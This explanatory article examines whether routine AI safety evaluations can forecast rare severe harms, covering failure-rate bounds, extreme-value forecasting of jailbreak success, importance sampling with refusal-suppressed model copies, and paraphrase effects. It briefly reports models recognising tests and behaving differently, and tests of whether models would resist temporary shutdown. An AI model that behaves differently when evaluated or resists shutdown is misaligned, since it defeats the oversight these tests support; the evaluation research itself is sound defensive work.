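# Can cheap routine evaluations anticipate rare severe harms from AI models?

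## What routine evaluations measure, and why rare harms escape them

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that produces text in response to a prompt. Before releasing a new model, developers test what it can do and whether it does things it should not, such as helping someone make a poison or break into a computer. Much of this testing consists of routine evaluations, which are inexpensive, mostly automated tests that developers rerun for each model version on a fixed or sampled set of prompts.

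These tests cover far fewer queries than a model handles after release. According to *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a developer might evaluate a model on thousands of examples, while the released model might process billions of queries a day. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week. A model's exposure is the number of queries, conversations or agent runs in which a failure could occur. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, and a run is one task from start to finish. With exposure this large, a failure too rare to appear in any test can still happen every day.

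### How a routine evaluation works

In Inspect, the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a test consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains prompts, each with an ideal answer or guidance for grading. The solver produces an answer to each prompt, in the simplest case by calling the model once. The scorer compares the answer with the expected text or has another model grade it. A scorer is more commonly called a grader, meaning a model or rule that labels an output as showing a given behaviour or not.

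To measure how often a new chatbot helps with dangerous requests, a developer can start with a published list of such requests. These lists are short. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts 520 prompts in AdvBench, 400 in HarmBench and 313 in StrongREJECT. The largest test set in that review, part of the multiple-choice test SafetyBench, has 2,100 questions. Software sends each request to the model and stores the answer. The model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same request can bring a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next. A grader then marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and the score is the share of harmful answers. When the next version of the chatbot is ready, the developer repeats the test and compares the two scores.

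The comparison is valid only if the grading stays the same, because otherwise a better score may reflect a more lenient grader. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, stresses this point. The network consists of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance mostly concerns tests of what models can do, but tests of harmful behaviour use the same methods.

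Most of the saving comes from automated grading, since nobody has to read the answers. The prompts usually exist already, and the budget determines how many are used. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, recommends such tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that the tests cannot meet every objective.

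Automation can also skew what evaluators measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who have decided to grade by machine will drift towards questions a machine can grade, and may end up measuring a stand-in for what they care about. Such a proxy test measures something easier to observe than the harm of interest, and evaluators take the result as a sign of that harm. The refusal test above is a proxy test because it counts harmful-looking answers, while the developer is worried about whether anybody gets hurt. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that safety scores can improve while the properties they stand for remain uncertain. So a routine evaluation can mislead evaluators even about common failures.

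### Rare, severe and idiosyncratic harm

A harm is rare when it occurs in a very small share of a model's uses. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals) that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after perhaps a million attempts in real use.

A harm is severe if it seriously damages people or systems, however often it happens. An agent that deletes the only copy of a hospital's patient records does severe harm, and if agents seldom do this, the harm is also rare.

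Harm can also be idiosyncratic, depending on an unusual combination of user, context and history. For example, a chatbot might suggest a two-day fast to a woman who mentioned her insulin forty messages earlier. Most people could follow the suggestion safely, so the chatbot's average score on questions about fasting would look fine. A grader that saw only the last exchange would find nothing wrong, and a larger set of single-message prompts would not reveal this sort of harm either.

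People who discuss testing often conflate three tasks that need different evidence: discovering that a failure exists, estimating how often it happens, and judging how bad its consequences are.

One reproducible example is enough to show that a model can fail in a particular way, even if the prompt was contrived. A clean test run is almost no evidence that the model can't fail that way, as Kaur points out, because a model capable of a very rare failure will nearly always produce a clean run too. Estimating how often a failure occurs takes many trials that resemble real use. A hundred jailbreaks by a determined expert show that the model has weaknesses, but not how often its users will run into one. Assessing consequences takes different evidence, because the label "harmful" covers both a rude joke and a workable recipe for a nerve agent. The label also does not show whether the recipe would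 help someone who already has a search engine. Evaluators study that with human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help.

Routine evaluations are built for estimating rates, and then only the rates of failures for which somebody has thought to write prompts.

### What a clean result rules out

If a model completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate may still be above zero, but we can use a short calculation to find which rates are implausible.

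Let p be the chance of failure on any one trial. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. Take the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Hence

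p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher than this, fewer than one run in 20 would show no failures. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a formula they call the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. It became relevant to surgeons a decade later, when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication absent from one series of patients may still occur in a later one.

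The bound matters for AI models because they handle so many queries. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the chance of failure per query, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out. A thousand trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion queries.

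| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 9.5 million |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 2,100 (part of SafetyBench) | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 30 million | 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million | 100 |

As the last row of the table shows, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million trials without a failure, some 14,000 times the largest test set listed. Even then, a billion queries could contain a hundred failures. For harms this rare, making a benchmark ten times larger would hardly help. Engineers who test safety-critical software and self-driving vehicles faced the same problem long before.

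The 3 million is an upper bound, but readers can easily mistake it for a forecast. A thousand trials without a failure are also consistent with a model that never fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when failures are rare, the exact version of this interval usually has a lower end of zero, and that raising it above zero takes an exceedingly large number of samples. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that analysts who use the upper bound in later decisions to be cautious may make worse decisions. It recommends drawing on whatever else is known about the event, which is sensible where such knowledge exists, but there may be very little of it for a new model's rarest failures.

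Small tests still have value, as Kaur argues against critics who consider them worthless. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has at least a 95% chance of exposing the problem. Small tests are much less likely to catch rarer failures. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure, and for a model that fails on 1 in 10,000, the chance is 94.9%.

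The same results can be expressed as a change in belief, which shows that a test with no failures is good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. If a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, 520 trials without a failure should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If both rates were ten times smaller, the same result would lower it only to about 44%. Kaur had to assume the failure rates in these calculations because developers publish few measured ones, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures.

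### Three assumptions behind the rule

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the test inputs resemble those in real use, and the grader makes no mistakes. Routine evaluations don't fully meet any of these conditions, so the rule gives testers too much assurance.

Test prompts are often not independent, because test writers produce many of them from a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will tend to refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With clusters of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones. The upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur calls this correction a first approximation, but more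 careful methods also raise the bound.

Asking a model the same question several times makes the verdict on each prompt more reliable, although it does not add independent prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, by collecting 20 answers to each prompt under varying random settings and treating the majority verdict as the truth. A single answer agreed with that verdict only 92.5% of the time, so a test with one answer per prompt would misclassify about 7.5% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three answers per prompt. That is a reasonable remedy when a model's answers vary between safe and unsafe, but it does not help detect the rarest failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a prompt that produces an unsafe answer once in a million draws, so that ten draws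 will almost certainly miss it.

The assumption about inputs can do more damage, because more testing cannot make up for its failure. If a model fails only in kinds of conversation that the test set lacks, a million trials without a failure put no upper limit on its failure rate in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and only 0.057 to the real queries. This gap is partly by design, because benchmark authors imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. The benchmarks might still resemble hostile traffic quite well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would let people outside the companies check. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently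 during it, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common.

If the grader catches only half of the real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, because a result of zero failures covers only the half it can catch. After 1,000 trials with no failures detected, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. A grader can also flag good answers by mistake. If it does so for one good answer in 1,000, a run of 30 million trials would produce about 30,000 false alarms for people to read, and the test would no longer be cheap.

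Even when a grader applies its instructions perfectly, its results depend on what someone chose to count as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other failure to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. Google's Gemma model produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10%. The number of failures to expect from either model in use therefore depends heavily on the definition.

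Researchers and developers have responded to these limits in five ways. Some estimate the probability of failure on each of a few thousand prompts and extrapolate to the worst prompt among millions. Others deliberately provoke failures to make them common enough to count, then correct for the provocation. More recently, some have replayed real conversations with a new model before its release, so that the test inputs are closer to those in actual use. Many evaluators screen with cheap tests first and reserve expensive human testing for areas where those tests suggest a problem. And some think the rarest harms will appear only in use, so developers should focus on detecting them early and limiting the damage.

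## The case for forecasting rare failures from small tests

A routine evaluation records only whether each answer was harmful. Two prompts can therefore get the same result, a refusal, even if one would produce a poison recipe once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a trillion. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed measuring this difference in probability and using it to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test.

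The method starts from the elicitation probability, p, the chance that a given prompt produces a specified behaviour when the model's answer is sampled at random. Many prompts that a model nearly always refuses have a small but nonzero p, so a developer can rank 1,000 prompts by how close they come to failure, even if none of them failed. If the highest values of p rise steadily as the number of prompts grows, the developer can extend the pattern to the number of prompts the model will receive in use. Anthropic compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and estimating how cold it is further down. The forecast could be wrong if the pattern changes beyond the tested range, just as a lake may have a cold layer below the deepest reading.

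The direct way to measure p is to collect many answers to each prompt and count the failures, but this takes a lot of computation when p is small. If the developer defines the failure as one exact sentence, they can instead multiply the model's probabilities for the words in that sentence to get the chance of the whole sentence. This takes much less computation because the model does not have to generate any answers. Most of Anthropic's experiments used this method.

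### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is that under fairly general conditions the maximum of a large sample of independent values from the same distribution follows one of three types of distribution. The type depends on the tail, the extreme end of the original distribution, which here means the few prompts that carry most of the risk. Tails that thin out roughly exponentially lead to the Gumbel type, heavier tails to the Fréchet type, and many tails with a hard upper limit to the Weibull type.

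A probability cannot exceed 1, so the researchers first stretch p onto a scale without an upper limit. Each prompt gets a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. A p of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, a p of 50% gives 0.37, and the score grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The researchers then assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel type. Their reason is an analogy. Searching for the worst of n prompts resembles optimisation, and a language model's errors are known to shrink in a regular way as developers spend more computation on optimising it. They offer this as intuition and not as a proof, so the case for the assumption rests mostly on how accurate the forecasts are.

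Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)

For high scores ε is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is then almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The researchers estimate a and b by fitting this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one prompt in n will exceed, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ:

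−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

The formula p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability. Since a is negative, every tenfold increase in n divides −log p by the same factor.

Suppose that the worst of 1,000 test prompts has a p of 1 in 10,000, while the tenth worst, which stands for the worst of a typical 100, has a p of 1 in a million. Then −log p is 13.8 for the worst of 100 and 9.2 for the worst of 1,000, so it shrinks by a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further factor of ten gives the forecast. (The real method would use all ten of the highest scores, which need not lie exactly on a line.)

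| Number of prompts | −log p of the worst prompt | p of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% |

If the developer asked each of the 1,000 test prompts once, the model would almost certainly pass, because even the worst prompt causes a failure only once in 10,000 attempts. The developer could then conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, using the rule of three. But with the elicitation probabilities from the same prompts, the developer could estimate that a million such prompts would include one that causes a failure about one time in 15.

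### Three measures of risk

Worst-query risk is the largest p among the n prompts a model receives. The table above shows forecasts of this risk, which corresponds roughly to the strength of the best jailbreak anyone will try.

Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. It suits a developer worried about prompts that work routinely. In the example, the line implies that about 1 prompt in 2.6 million would succeed more than 10% of the time.

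Aggregate risk is the chance of seeing at least one failure when each of the n prompts gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if every individual p is low. With a million prompts drawn from the distribution in the example, the aggregate risk is about 74%, although the worst prompt would typically succeed only 6.5% of the time. The rest of the risk comes from thousands of prompts with smaller probabilities. Anthropic's researchers observed the same effect in their own data. When a single success would be a catastrophe, aggregate risk is the most important measure, and a developer who looked only for one very effective jailbreak would underestimate it.

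### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out one piece of information. The researchers discarded any prompt that already contained the key word of the answer. They then calculated p for a specified sentence, or for the key word within it, in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

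They divided the prompts into separate sets, with 100 to 1,000 prompts for each test and 10,000 to 90,000 to represent later use. They could calculate p for every prompt, so they could check each forecast against the true value. They also compared their method with a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and uses it to estimate the extremes. Ordinary prompts therefore largely determine the baseline's forecast, while their straight-line method uses only the ten worst prompts.

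The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What the researchers forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line did better on every measure. Its worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900. But its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. A developer would usually get a useful estimate but sometimes a very poor one, and the method doesn't yet come with error bars to help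 tell them apart. Some of the large misses may not matter, since it makes little practical difference whether a prompt works once in a trillion attempts or once in a quadrillion. In absolute terms, the average errors were all below two percentage points.

Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. Worst-query forecasts were too low 34% of the time with the straight line and 72% of the time with the baseline. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts also reduced the straight line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.08 for the baseline.

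The gap was widest for behaviour frequency. For this measure, the researchers made forecasts only for prompts so rare that a test set would not be expected to contain even one, a situation routine evaluations handle badly. Averaging forecasts from many random test sets halved the error again, but a developer with only one test set can't do that.

A smaller experiment addressed the objection that an answer can be harmful without matching one exact sentence. The researchers collected 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where failures were rare, and counted an answer as a failure if the key word appeared anywhere in it. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst prompt in use would be no worse than the worst one in the test. When no test prompt produced a failure more than half the time but some later prompt did, the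 method predicted this in 75% of cases. These forecasts were easier in that they extended to at most 10,000 prompts, but they took more computation, since a test of 1,000 prompts meant generating at least 100,000 answers.

Anthropic also tried the method on misaligned actions, which serve an AI system's own power or survival against its developer's wishes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions with which a company adapts a model to a job such as medical advice or sales. Under each system prompt, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would accept a temporary shutdown, and measured the probability that it would choose the misaligned option. The forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where the misaligned option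 was not the more likely one under any system prompt in the test, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the method lost much of its advantage. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do when acting freely.

### What the experiments did not test

The test prompts and the later prompts in these experiments always came from the same source. This rules out distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model is tested on and those it receives in use. Anthropic's researchers suggest building the test set from past conversations or a small trial release, which would help with ordinary users but less with attackers. In the experiments, a model wrote all the prompts for a substance independently of one another, from a single set of instructions. A person trying to get a recipe will notice which attempts came close and build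 on them, so their ninetieth attempt could be much more effective than the most effective of 90,000 independent ones.

The researchers also never checked a forecast across more than about three orders of magnitude, and going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion queries takes six. They expect the line to continue, and point out that a billion is only a little further along on a logarithmic plot. This is a reasonable guess if the line is right, but a small error in its slope produces a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended. Suppose the worst of the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example had a p of 1 in 3,200 instead of 1 in 10,000. The forecast for the worst of a million would rise from 6.5% to 20%. With a p of 1 in 32,000, it would fall to 1.3%. Chance alone will often move the top score of a test by more than that. Fitting ten scores instead of two makes the line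 more stable but doesn't remove the problem.

A developer also can't easily check from a small test whether the tail has the right shape. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the toxicity of four open models' answers and estimated the tail index, a number that is zero for exponential tails, positive for heavier ones and negative for tails with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, a large change, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 31,400 prompts if only the top 5% of scores count as the tail.

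One of Zhou's results supports the straight line. The toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1, and on that scale the tails looked very heavy. After Zhou transformed the scores to a scale without limits, the tail indices were between −0.18 and 0, close to the exponential tail that the Gumbel type requires. This support is only indirect, because toxicity ratings are not elicitation probabilities.

Another weakness is that a developer has to choose the target sentences in advance, so the count misses the same instructions given in different words. Some of the targets were also only distantly related to severe harm. One concerned which strain of anthrax a Japanese cult had used, a historical detail. The forecasts therefore share the weakness of any proxy test, because they predict whether a model will produce chosen words rather than whether someone will get hurt.

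Other researchers have begun to look for ways to measure p for harmful answers in general with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates p for 7,725 paraphrased requests from StrongREJECT and uses 30% of them to forecast the highest p among the other 70%. This is useful evidence that extreme value theory can work with a broader definition of harm, but the forecast covered only a little more than twice as many requests as it was based on. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes more precise estimates for individual prompts, which a developer could use in Anthropic's forecast. Both papers rely on techniques that make rare outputs easier to observe, such as importance sampling.

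### Why the line overshoots, and when it falls short

In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers noticed that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further ahead they looked. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) attributes this to how the method estimates the rarity of each of the ten highest scores. Fitting the line requires these estimates, which can only be based on each score's rank. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the method assumes that 1 prompt in 1,001 would exceed the highest score, 2 in 1,001 would exceed the second highest, and so on.

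These shares are correct on average, but the line uses their logarithms, and the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average. On the logarithmic scale, the highest of 1,000 scores is on average about as rare as 1 in 1,780, so the method treats the top score as more common than it usually is. The error is small for the tenth highest score, where the method assumes about 1 in 100 and the corresponding figure is 1 in 105. As a result, the fitted line climbs too fast and the forecast is too high.

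This error occurs even if the tail is perfectly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate its size for a line fitted to ten scores and extended a hundredfold. In the earlier example, their result implies that if the true value for the worst of 100,000 prompts were 1.7%, the average forecast from 1,000 prompts would correspond to about 6%. Other ways of estimating rarity from rank remove this average error, but forecasts still vary randomly from one test set to the next.

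An overestimate could waste a developer's time and money, but it is at least a mistake on the safe side. The scores of rarer prompts may also depart from the line. The forecast overestimates by more if they rise more slowly than the line, and underestimates if they rise faster.

The forecast can be far too low if the test misses a whole cluster of prompts that are much more likely to cause failures. If a type of jailbreak makes up 1 in 20,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no example of it, while 100,000 prompts in use will contain about five. When the test contains none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the line describes only those prompts. This can happen even when the test set is a fair random sample, so the problem does not depend on distribution shift. A better formula won't solve it. As Schwarzer and Niekum argue, if a model's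 scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, nobody can forecast the rare scores from the common ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were too low on real data too. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They were forecasting for only about eight times as many prompts, while Anthropic's method stayed reasonably accurate over several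 hundredfold on prompts that a model had written from a single recipe. Real prompts are probably much more varied, and variety makes missed clusters more likely.

An offensive first word is a mild failure. Whether forecasts are too high or too low also seems to depend on what the developer measures. In an earlier version of the same paper, Schwarzer and Niekum tested one small model on a broader sample of WildChat prompts. Their forecasts of the longest answer and the most toxic answer were too high on average, which they attribute to scores reaching a ceiling. A developer therefore can't correct the error by always adjusting the forecast in the same direction.

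### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. The shape of the tail depends on the model, so further training can alter it. At each training step, they randomly split a large pool of prompts into a small test set and a large set that represents later use. They fit the line to the small set, measure its error on the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

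Without safeguards, this procedure could make the forecast accurate by making the model fail so widely that its worst failures are easy to predict. To discourage this, a prompt can influence the training only when doing so would lower that prompt's risk score. The training also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

They tested the method on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose instructions contained a password it was never to reveal. Most of the prompts were moderately good attempts to extract the password, and a few were much stronger, computer-optimised attacks, kept rare enough that a small test would usually miss them. Training with the method reduced the forecast's average squared error about 60-fold, so the typical error fell nearly 8-fold. Training the model directly to keep the password secret lowered the worst-case risk about as much, but it improved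 the squared error less than sixfold and changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts over a hundred times more.

The second test used a simple simulated world in which an agent had to reach a goal and a small share of the layouts contained traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as training the agent directly to perform better. It did better than the other approach only after the researchers also corrected each forecast using its past errors, which raised the factor to 52 for the new method and 26 for the other approach. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3.

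These results are encouraging for small models, but it is unclear how well they carry over to large ones. Schwarzer and Niekum report improvements in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In the earlier version of their paper, three runs of the password game at that size gave an average improvement factor of only 1.4, partly because the forecasts had been better to begin with. The password experiment also gave the training an advantage a developer might not have. The researchers tested the trained model on new passwords, but the strong attacks came from the same family as those in the training pool. A developer using this method would first need examples of the rare prompts that make the tail depart from a straight line.

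## The case for provoking rare failures and correcting for it

An evaluator can measure a prompt's elicitation probability directly by counting the failures among many answers. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, even a rough estimate takes tens of thousands of answers per prompt. With importance sampling, the evaluator instead collects answers from an altered version of the model that fails often, then calculates how likely the original model would have been to give the same answers. This measures the elicitation probability of a single prompt, whereas the forecasts in the previous section extend such probabilities to untested prompts.

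### How the correction works

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, which is the product of its word probabilities, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all harmful answers:

p = Σ P(x) h(x)

The evaluator draws k answers from the altered model and calculates

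estimate of p = (1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

The weight of an answer x is P(x)/Q(x). If the altered model gives a failing answer a thousand times more often than the original does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions. The altered model gives answer x with probability Q(x), and the answer then adds [P(x)/Q(x)] h(x) to the sum. The average contribution of one draw is therefore

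Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x) = Σ P(x) h(x) = p

Q cancels out, so the altered model only has to be able to give every harmful answer that the original could give. It doesn't have to resemble the original in any other way.

Suppose a model can respond to a prompt with harmful answer A, harmful answer B or a refusal, and the evaluator draws ten answers from an altered version.

| Answer | Probability, original model | Probability, altered model | Weight | Times drawn | Contribution |
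|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.01% | 40% | 0.00025 | 4 | 0.0010 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Refusal | 99.988% | 50% | not needed | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.0012. Dividing by ten gives 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300, which is the true value. A less typical draw, with five As and no Bs, would give nearly the same estimate, 0.000125. Ten answers from the original model would almost certainly all have been refusals.

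The example works well because the two weights are similar. An ideal altered model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original does. Every weight would then equal p, so a single answer would be enough to determine p. Nobody can construct this model without already knowing p, so researchers try to approximate it.

### Correct on average but usually too low

An altered model that fails often can still be a bad choice if it rarely produces the original model's most common failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. Suppose the altered model in the example gave answer B half the time but answer A only once in 100,000. B would have a weight of 0.00004 and A a weight of 10. In 99% of tests of 1,000 answers, there would be about 500 Bs and no A, and the estimate would be about 0.00002,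 a sixth of the true value. In the other 1%, a single A would push the estimate above 0.01, more than 80 times the true value.

These errors cancel out over many tests, but a developer who runs one test will almost certainly underestimate the risk. The developer could not detect the problem from the results, because every weight they saw would be the same. Yang and colleagues point out that the weights in a sample cannot show whether the sample has missed an important type of failure.

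Long answers make the weights less stable because small differences between the models multiply with each word. If the altered model gave each word of a 100-word answer a probability 10% higher than the original did, it would produce the whole answer almost 14,000 times as often.

### An unsafe copy of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers at New York University and Columbia University applied importance sampling to harmful answers from chatbots. They first checked how much a test with one answer per prompt would miss. They sent the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, to five open models trained to refuse them. For each request, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, and 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A grader scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers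 counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who saw only the greedy answers would consider four of these models almost perfectly safe. Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests after 1,000 answers to each.

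Grading errors could account for some of the increase. If a grader mislabelled one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer even if the model had refused every time. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this grader made far fewer mistakes, at least on Olmo's refusals. But the researchers acknowledge that graders are fallible, and importance sampling cannot correct a wrong label.

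The researchers created the altered models with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They compared each model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, identified a difference associated with refusing, and partly cancelled it. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers, but they were less like what the original model would write, so the correction weights varied more.

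To limit this variation, the researchers could blend the word probabilities of the steered and original models, or have the steered model write only the beginning of an answer and let the original finish it. After the switch, the word probabilities are the same as the original model's, so only the beginning affects the weight. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings for each model.

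Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas direct sampling would find no failure 95% of the time. This reduction is useful, but a small test still could not estimate the probability of a failure that occurs once in a billion answers.

The researchers also couldn't check their smallest estimates. They compared the method with direct counts from 10,000 answers, which can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, and excluded requests with a direct count of zero. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer 5 times in a trillion. That estimate may be right, but under-coverage would also produce a very low number.

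They also tested milder failures by asking two of the models harmless but leading questions that invited them to flatter the user or invent facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer failure.

### Small changes in wording

The researchers then had xAI's Grok-3 paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. Although the paraphrases were not attempts to get around a refusal, they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The most effective paraphrase raised the estimated probability from about 1 in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B.

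Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, because some will be too high by chance. But direct sampling confirmed that the effect was large. For each of 100 requests, the researchers collected 100 new answers to the original and 100 to its most harmful paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

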